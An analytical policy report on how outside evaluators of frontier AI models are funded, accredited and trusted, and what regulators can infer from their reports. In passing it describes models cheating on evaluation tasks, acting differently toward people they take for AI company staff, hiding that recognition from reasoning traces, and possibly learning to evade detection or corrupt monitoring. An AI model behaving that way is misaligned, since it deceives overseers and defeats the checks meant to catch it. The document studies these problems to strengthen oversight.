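The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 to test advanced models and study serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and gave it no regulatory powers. It tests models before release with the developers' agreement. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed non-binding memorandums with the government that included cooperation with the institute. The institute publishes research, free testing software and some of its results, including those on Claude Mythos Preview. British regulators can use these findings but are not required to.

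The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this year. It still belongs to the Commerce Department, evaluates models for safety and capabilities, and has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its access to models is also voluntary. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024.

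The White House finalised that framework in August 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House still had not published it a month later. Outsiders therefore could not read what the companies had agreed to or what, if anything, would follow from a bad result.

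CAISSI has also stopped publishing its own reports on models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now also its acting director. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a separate NIST programme, announced in July, that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data.

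Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters, citing The Information, had reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

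Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both could be right. The evaluators would be closer to the people who can act on a warning, as officials did when they ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June. But as long as CAISSI publishes nothing, neither Congress nor the public can tell whether anyone has toned down a finding.

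The ABC News article compares AI testing with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI tests AI models but does not publish the data or set national standards, and no US regulator has to act on its findings.

### Britain's market for private assurance

In addition to running its institute, the UK government wants private companies to do much of the everyday checking of AI, which British officials call "assurance". In a roadmap from September 2025, it promised to bring together a group of organisations to draft a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assurers need, and work out what information companies should give assurers. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. The government preferred to begin with the competence of individual professionals because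 technical standards were still too immature to support accrediting whole firms.

This policy could produce more evaluators, and every arrangement in the table except a government institute depends on a good supply of them. But the client still chooses and pays the evaluator. Gujarat's auditors also had certificates and science degrees, so better qualifications alone will not solve the conflict of interest.

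### Jobs, computing credits and funders

An evaluator can depend on a developer without receiving a fee, for example when staff move between the two. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. This is a fair reason to hire them, but a less convincing one for letting them assess their former employer straight away. Moves from evaluators to developers are at least as awkward, and the EU does not prohibit them for the experts it appoints.

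Computing power creates a less visible tie between evaluators and the companies that supply it. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for example, used far more computing credits in six days than most non-profits could afford. Developers and cloud companies often give researchers free credits, but they can decline to renew them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats credits and charitable grants differently. It counts a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because the provider of the computing power can't withdraw it at will, but counts credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. The prospect of losing credits can influence an evaluator even without a threat, because it can work out for itself which findings might endanger next year's supply.

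Philanthropic funding avoids this problem, but several evaluators rely on the same few funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has supported both SecureBio and Redwood Research. If a funder cares most about catastrophic risks, the evaluators it supports will probably study those risks more than discrimination or fraud. A change in the funder's strategy could also hurt several evaluators at once.

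### The dispute over effective altruism

Coefficient Giving grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI. The movement's links with evaluators became a political issue in September 2026. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism.

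A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR also says it takes no funding from frontier developers.

These replies answer the narrower charges. METR has no developer's fee to lose, and the board seat came too late to influence the investigation directly. It would still be better if evaluators had to disclose such ties, including a close relative's talks about a job, in the report, so that readers didn't have to learn of them from the press.

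The two complaints also imply opposite biases. Loyalty to effective altruism would presumably lead METR to exaggerate the danger, while friendship with the companies would lead it to play the danger down. Its published work fits neither pattern very well. METR rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research as inadequate, but it also concluded that OpenAI's Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. A few reports can't rule out bias, but critics who can find a mistake in an evaluator's methods have a stronger case than those who can point only to its friends and beliefs.

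The proposed replacements also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI complains that many existing tests measure only performance. It has no obvious link to effective altruism, but it has an interest in keeping its clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. They have the expertise, but each would gain from a rival's delay, and few would give a competitor the access that a thorough test requires.

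### Who has the means to evaluate at all?

Independence from developers is of limited use to an organisation that cannot run a test. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing power, data, funding and access to the model. They looked at who held each in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and in three joint testing exercises by an international network of government institutes.

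In the African projects, control over the design alone never gave more than partial independence. Uhura's team designed its own benchmark for African languages but ran it through commercial interfaces with free credits from OpenAI. IrokoBench, another language benchmark, relied on five short-term sources of computing power. Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and both controlled their infrastructure as well as their design. One, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours of processor time, which a foundation grant paid for.

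Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also worked from public documents and only a few cases. The pattern is still useful to a regulator, who might otherwise assume that whoever wrote a test could also run it again.

Money is only one obstacle. In a study of AI for ultrasound scans during pregnancy, hospitals in five African countries supplied images while researchers elsewhere designed and ran the evaluation. The whole study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional support and a say in the design.

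The joint exercises divided the work in a similar way. The lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran any models. There is no record that Canada ran models in any of the three exercises either, so national income can't fully explain how the work was divided. Both countries may have chosen their roles.

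This division can affect the results. Automated scoring in the agent exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had Kiswahili speakers who could spot such errors, but the scoring tools belonged to the lead institutes. No Indian institute took part. A regulator in Nairobi that relied on those scores could be badly misled about how safe an AI agent is for Kenyan users.

None of the twelve African projects had documented access to a model before its release or to the internals of a closed one, so their findings came too late to influence a launch. Adan and colleagues want participants in joint tests to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. They also call for multi-year funding, because credits and grants run out while new models keep appearing. A pooled fund could pay for permanent staff and computing power in countries that have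 neither, but evaluators there would still need the developer's consent, or a regulator able to compel access, to test an unreleased model.

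## What standards would make an evaluator's work credible?

An evaluator with no ties to the developer can still run a bad test, and the official who reads the report may not have the expertise to notice. Standards give that official something to check the work against. Some cover the evaluator's competence, impartiality and security. Others cover testing methods, and others set the pass mark, meaning how safe a system must be. AI already has plenty of general rules for evaluators but fewer for methods, and nobody has agreed on a pass mark for frontier models.

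### Competence, methods and pass marks

In Gujarat, the law set clear pollution limits and the measurements were routine, but the audits were largely worthless because the auditors were unreliable.

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol had a different weakness. Few organisations know more about measuring AI agents, but METR's estimates of how long a task Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If a law had banned models that can complete 100-hour tasks, METR could not have said whether Sol broke it.

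A regulator can see from SecureBio's results that Sol refused fewer dangerous prompts than the best models did, but not whether Sol's safeguards are good enough. No law or standard sets a minimum refusal rate, and even the best models' rate might be too low.

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the main ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Accrediting evaluators would not prevent these failures, because a competent laboratory can still measure the wrong things accurately.

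For now, developers mostly set their own pass marks in their safety frameworks. Apollo Research is an evaluator that studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove each developer's safety claims. This gives the evaluator a definite statement to test. But, as with the safety frameworks in Illinois, a developer could promise very little unless a regulator specified the claims.

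Accountants already have a general framework for such work, ISAE 3000. It separates five roles: the party responsible for the subject matter, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work, the independent practitioner, and the people who rely on the report. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, argues that the field has this framework but lacks the right content for it. The roles are still useful for spotting conflicts of interest. In Illinois, for example, the developer will be both the responsible party and the party that commissions the audit.

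### The international standards

Accreditation bodies such as the Dutch RvA judge assessors largely against standards from two international organisations, ISO and IEC. Each standard covers a different job.

| Standard | Who follows it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Measuring something with a suitable method and accounting for the uncertainty |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining an item or site, often with professional judgement, to see whether it meets requirements |
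| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditing how an organisation runs its processes |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Deciding whether a product meets requirements and issuing a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that develop, provide or use AI | Managing AI through policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements on top of ISO/IEC 17021-1, including auditors' knowledge of AI |

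Suppose several assessors examine face-recognition software that spots banned spectators at stadium entrances. A laboratory working to ISO/IEC 17025 would measure how often the software mistakes one face for another. An inspection body could visit a stadium and judge whether the cameras and lighting suit the software. A product certifier would use the evidence to decide whether to certify it. A management-system certifier would look at how the company approves releases and handles complaints, and might never measure an error rate.

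None of these standards specifies how to test a frontier model. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose, which is easier in established fields. A chemist can check an instrument against a purchased sample with a known concentration of lead, but AI evaluators can't buy a model whose ability to help a terrorist is already known. An evaluator like SecureBio could probably meet the standard's rules on impartiality, confidentiality and records long before it could fully meet those on methods.

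An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is particularly easy to misread. It means that a certifier has audited the company's system for managing AI and found that it meets the standard, not that any particular model has passed a safety test. The company decides how much risk to accept. The certificate covers only the activities in its stated scope, which may leave out the product a customer cares about. Auditors examine a sample of the records and normally return once a year, while a frontier developer may release several models between visits.

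For a regulator, the certificate is still some evidence that the company keeps records and has put someone in charge of AI risks, but it would not have shown that Sol's railfree variant could design DNA sequences to evade screening.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's harmonised standards should eventually turn the AI Act's general requirements for high-risk systems into criteria an assessor can check. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286:2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI.

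EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system. It sets no limit on false matches, and it does not by itself let the stadium company avoid a notified body. To avoid one, the company would need standards or common specifications for the requirements on the system itself, such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

Europe could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the AI Act addresses the harm a product could do to people's health, safety and rights.

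The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The Act was not final until 2024, so the experts began drafting while its text was still changing. They also needed agreement among many national delegations on questions that researchers had not settled, such as how to measure bias. Experts writing standards for lifts could largely describe what good engineers already did, but those writing the AI standards often had to work out what good practice was. In October 2025, the two organisations agreed to speed up the most delayed drafts by giving them to a small group of experts and allowing publication without a separate final vote.

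A small group can work faster, but outsiders find it harder to see who shaped the text. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has called for more openness in how these organisations develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Companies can usually afford to send more experts to meetings than consumer groups can. For biometric systems, companies would be helping to write the standards that determine whether a provider needs an outside assessor.

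### Rules for the test itself

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the most detailed official advice for outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, completed it in July. It covers software-scored tests that evaluators adopt from others.

The guidance warns against a common mistake in elicitation. If evaluators report the score on the same questions they used to refine their prompts and settings, they may overstate the model's ability, because they have fitted the prompts to those questions. The guidance recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

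- a handful, perhaps two to five, for a first look at how the model behaves;
- 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings;
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which evaluators should not look at until they have finished adjusting.

For a test with 200 questions, that leaves about 50 for the final score. If the model answers 60% of these correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. An evaluator could narrow the margin by using more questions, and the guidance allows a smaller share for adjustment when the test is large. Running each question several times also reduces the error from variation in the model's answers, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of questions.

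If another AI model does the scoring, evaluators should check a sample of its scores against human scores. They should also keep complete logs and record which provider ran the model, since the same model can perform differently across providers. Reading the transcripts can reveal whether a model cheated, misunderstood the instructions or refused without saying so.

The guidance does not cover tests of AI agents and safeguards, expert assessments, studies of how much a model helps a human user, or how to interpret results. Much of METR's and SecureBio's work on Sol therefore falls outside it, although the advice on logs and separate question sets would still be useful for that work.

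### How sure can the auditor be?

A regulator also needs to know how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. Each level includes the access an auditor has at the levels below it.

| Level | What the auditor must see | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, reasoning traces, filters that can be switched off, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, practices that differ from the documents |
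| AAL-2, moderate: months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years | All models and training data, any system or decision, internal messages about safety | Most concealment, large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
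| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, and company sites at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

The levels describe confidence in an audit's conclusion, not the safety of the model, and none sets a safety standard that a model must meet to pass. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a model is dangerous, while an AAL-1 audit of a safe model would leave considerable doubt about its safety.

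Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They acknowledge that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. Their example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week test found no evidence that the AI system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure, which would be much more useful to an attorney general in Illinois.

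They estimate the cost at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels, but stress that these figures are very uncertain. Even the highest is small compared with the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer subject to the Illinois audit, and finding staff may be a bigger obstacle than cost.

The paper that proposes the AAL scale projected that AAL-2 would become practical in early to mid-2026. METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI came close to AAL-2 in some ways, but they were much shorter than it requires and covered narrow questions. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and the paper asks the field to set up a programme to accredit them. AAL-3 bars the audited company from paying the auditor.

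### The codes that evaluators and developers wrote

There is no official standard for evaluators of frontier models, so some evaluators have written their own. According to its *Governance* page, the non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters.

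The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets further conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. Developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees and be able to speak directly to the board. Companies should work with several evaluators, let them say publicly where their conclusions differ, and not retaliate over unflattering findings. Redactions should be temporary and limited to matters such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

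The letter has no force unless a company accepts its terms or a regulator adopts them. It also concerns the relationship between evaluator and company much more than the quality of the tests.

Developers have their own code, in which the Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods or supply expertise that the company lacks. These assessments support two internal stages, in which the company first assesses what the model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. The outside evaluator here helps with the company's risk assessment, whereas the open letter treats evaluators as a check on the company. A regulator should ask which of these roles an evaluator had.

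*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve members have close ties to the AI industry and to the same charitable funders. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in AEF-1, the evaluators' code. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, which misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. METR could correctly answer no even though one person on its assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

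AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling the evaluator that tests it, but does not expressly bar control by a competitor. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but would not rule out the assessment because of it. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

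These criticisms of the checklist are fair, though AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover job talks. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for that example, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. But a standard should not rely on evaluators volunteering more than it requires. Adding questions about recent jobs, pending offers and competitors' stakes would close most of these gaps without making it harder to hire experienced people, since those who disclose such ties need not be excluded.

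### Comparing evaluators with one another

Laboratories that test blood or drinking water often take part in proficiency tests. An organiser sends them identical samples, compares their results and investigates any outliers. ISO/IEC 17025 calls for such comparisons where they are available and appropriate. Evaluators of frontier models have no regular programme of this kind.

An easy first step would be to give several teams the same transcripts to score. This would show whether they agree on what counts as cheating or a dangerous answer, without requiring access to an unreleased model. Organisers could then give the teams a shared model with a planted ability, which would test how well they draw out the ability as well as how they score the results.

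Repeating a whole evaluation shows more, but the results are harder to interpret. If two teams each test the same model on their own set of 50 questions, and its true success rate is 60%, chance alone could easily put their scores up to 19 points apart. Using the same questions would reduce the gap, but any flaws in the questions would affect both teams' results. Close agreement would show that others can repeat the test, but it might be little evidence that the test measures the right thing.

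Peer reviewers can question an evaluator's choice of test. The EU tried this in 2025 through a network of evaluators that the AI Office had set up. According to the European Commission, the network's members come from research institutions, industry and public bodies. The network grew out of a December workshop with more than 70 organisations, and the Commission held another in Brussels on 28 April 2025.

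Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that network members had reviewed outside assessments of models at a workshop the previous week. The Commission told EU lawmakers that the exercise would inform secondary legislation on evaluations, presumably the regulation it adopted in July 2026, and that it planned no more workshops. Peer review could increase companies' worries about confidentiality, because a useful reviewer has to see details of the test and perhaps the model's answers. The Commission could reduce the risk of leaks by using a few security-vetted reviewers, but a small group is more likely to miss the same problems.

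Bertuzzi's report gives no figures on how often the reviewers disagreed. Published measurements of disagreement between independent teams testing the same frontier model are generally hard to find, and the closest evidence covers only parts of an evaluation. The physicians' ratings in the medical test NOHARM suggest that experts can agree closely on well-defined items, but METR's estimates for Sol suggest that two teams could still get enormously different results if they make different scoring choices.

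AISI expects shared best practice between institutes to make evaluations easier to compare, but nobody will know how much it has helped without repeated tests. The forum has asked companies to let evaluators publish their disagreements. These would provide evidence with little extra work, because several teams often already test the same model before a release.

### Should accreditation start now?

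The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes checks on AI as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Accreditation could bring some order to them by letting regulators and customers see which evaluators have shown they are competent.

The White House accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the promised assessments or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, defined criteria and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate".

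The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Accreditation rules would probably bring Schellman customers and disadvantage evaluators that lack its experience with certificates. The gap in the accord is still real. Desai also warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers. It could shut out small evaluators too. For example, a non-profit with five biologists may be the least able to pay for an accreditation audit even if it is the best judge of a virology test.

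Organisations without Schellman's commercial interest also want accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit evaluators and help fund them. It says safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by companies or vendors they select. That is slightly overstated, since METR has tested Chinese models without their developers' involvement. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates with endorsements for specialties. They also want an "auditor of auditors", similar to the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

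Specialties matter because no single evaluator can judge everything. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, a standard few evaluators could meet alone. A certificate that didn't specify an evaluator's specialties might lead a regulator to trust a cybersecurity firm's judgment on biology.

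The best reason to wait is that today's methods may soon stop working. In August 2026, as Krywko reported, Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people they took for AI company staff. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning traces that they had recognised the person. According to Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, newer models no longer do. If a 2025 standard had told evaluators to look for such signs in the traces, accredited evaluators might still be looking for them and reporting no problems.

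The US standards institute NIST has avoided this problem in its plans for an international standard on AI testing. Because methods are changing quickly, it proposed a general framework that would help people design suitable tests without prescribing particular ones. A draft from the engineering association IEEE, which its working group approved in April 2026, is more detailed and sets up scores for the principles behind trustworthy AI, including robustness and safety. A score is easier for a regulator to use, but companies will then aim for a high score, even if it turns out to measure the wrong things.

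The risk of locking in bad methods comes mostly from rules about testing. Rules on conflicts of interest, information security, record-keeping and honest reporting of uncertainty are unlikely to go out of date when the next model appears, so an accreditation scheme could begin with these. It could also require evaluators to justify their choice of tests instead of prescribing a list. Laboratory accreditation offers a precedent called "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory update its methods within a defined field without seeking approval for each change.

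Desai describes an arrangement with a similar mix of fixed and changing parts. It pairs SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's controls over data and systems, with a certificate for AI agents that requires new technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests may still be too infrequent for a frontier developer, but they suit changing software far better than a certificate that lasts for years.

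The AI Office's planned scores for evaluators could be a cautious start for Europe. A score can change as an evaluator gains experience, and a new organisation that scores low on management could still score high on biology. The European Commission still treats its criteria as provisional, but it would help if the AI Office also set a date to review them, because evaluators that have spent money meeting the first version will have a reason to defend it.

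## What should an evaluation report tell a regulator, and what should follow from it?

An official can judge an evaluation only if the evaluator has written down what it tested and how. It also helps if the authority has decided, before the report arrives, which results would justify which response. Some evaluators of frontier models now write fairly complete reports, but authorities have published much less about how they would respond.

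### The minimum contents

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A regulator who has to act on a model test needs more specific information. The table lists nine items and shows how METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol measures up on each.

| What the report should state | Why a regulator needs it | METR's report on Sol |
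|---|---|---|
| Model version | A finding about one version may not hold for another | Yes: the final version and the railfree one |
| Question asked | A test of ability reveals little about safeguards or behaviour | Yes: mainly whether Sol could fully automate AI research |
| Access and time | The evaluator cannot rule out what it had no chance to see | Partly: lists the access, but not the number of days |
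| Elicitation | A low score may only reflect a lack of effort | Partly: names the task set and agent software, but not the effort spent on improving the score |
| Results with uncertainty | A single figure can look more precise than it is | Yes: three estimates, two with margins of error |
| Limits | Officials may apply the result to questions it doesn't answer | Yes: METR considers none of the estimates robust |
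| Conflicts of interest | Officials can look harder at conclusions that suit the evaluator | Partly: discloses the confidentiality agreement, but not free computing |
| Developer's edits | The developer may have softened the text | Mostly: METR says its conclusions and tone did not change, but lists no other edits |
| Expiry condition | Developers update models, and evaluators find better methods | No |

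This is a good result for a report that no law required. The missing information on conflicts of interest is on METR's website, where METR says it takes no payment for evaluations but receives access and tokens (the units in which developers sell use of their models) from companies. Including a sentence about this in each report would save officials from having to look for it.

The lack of an expiry condition is more serious. METR based its conclusion about automated research partly on test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It could have added that the conclusion would lapse if OpenAI trained Sol further, or if someone found a way to make Sol complete long tasks without cheating. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold.

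An official could easily misread the evidence without METR's reasoning. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection. An official who only counted incidents in the two reports would conclude that the later model was safer.

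### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot for hacking instructions 300 times and the safeguards hold every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the safeguards fail with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* clean attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

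(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 attempts without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If the safeguards fail once, the evaluator needs about 4,700 attempts in total to show the same.

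A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. If users send a million such requests a month, it would mean 1,000 dangerous answers.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts represent what the chatbot will face in use. An attacker who adapts breaks this assumption by noticing which wordings almost worked and changing them until one succeeds, rather than picking requests at random from the evaluator's list. The attacker can then reuse that wording or post it online, after which the safeguards may fail nearly every time. Three thousand rewordings of one question also make the calculation unreliable, because they are far from independent.

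For deliberate attacks, a regulator learns more from how much skill and time testers needed to break the safeguards, or spent without breaking them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its June 2026 launch. None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Within days of the launch, Amazon's researchers reported a much narrower bypass. The earlier testing suggested that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it could not rule out narrow ones, as Anthropic had said.

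### How often is an alarm right?

A test can also raise false alarms. Imagine that one frontier model in ten is dangerous. A test has 80% sensitivity, so it catches 80% of the dangerous models, and 90% specificity, so it clears 90% of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous models | 80 | 20 |
| 900 safe models | 90 | 810 |

Only 80 of the 170 alarms (about 47%) are correct. The test is reasonably good, but safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that false alarms outnumber correct ones. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, about 7% of alarms would be correct.

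A regulator that permanently banned every model with an alarm would therefore be wrong more often than right. Suppose it gives the 170 models a second test that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's. The second test would flag 64 of the dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones, so about 88% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous.

The second test clears 16 dangerous models that the first had caught, and waiting for it could let a dangerous model do harm. A sensible regulator might restrict a model briefly after one credible alarm and require confirmation before a lasting ban. But the confirming test has to be different enough from the first. If both teams use the same flawed questions, they will probably make the same mistake, and the 88% would be far too high.

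Nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous or how sensitive most tests are, but the example still shows that an alarm from a "90% accurate" test is not necessarily 90% likely to be right.

### Has an outside test changed an official decision?

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest documented case, although the outsider, Amazon, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the bypass and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

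At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next afternoon, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down and imposed the export controls that evening.

Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the problem seriously and either fixing it or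 pausing access.

To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, a White House official said OpenAI did not need permission to release Sol.

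The Amazon finding thus led to an official decision, and a government evaluator's tests came before its reversal. It is less clear how much those tests influenced the reversal. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the order is harder to explain, but the public has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI found.

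The evidence from other releases is weaker. CAISI tested Sol before its general release, but no published evidence shows that the results changed OpenAI's plans or the government's position. In November, Anthropic held back a frontier model for six weeks. METR, SecureBio and Accenture had staff embedded in the company, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive attributing the pause to the company's own finding that its misuse classifiers were not good enough. There appears to be no public record of a finding by METR, SecureBio or a similar independent evaluator that changed an official decision or stopped a release. Their findings may have influenced developers privately.

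### Who should receive the findings?

| Channel | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer | The developer can correct errors and start on a fix | It can also delay, soften or withhold the report |
| Directly to the regulator | Officials see the original text | Errors may go unnoticed, and the evaluator may lose its access |
| To both at once | The developer can respond while officials keep the original | The evaluator needs permission or legal protection |
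| In public | Other experts can check the work | Attackers can read it too |

It is usually best to send the same written report to the developer and the regulator at the same time. In June, Anthropic and the government both heard about Amazon's finding, but they did not work from a shared document. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence, and it had to guess which report had led to the order. If both had received the same text with the exact prompts, they could have started by testing whether weaker models did the same.

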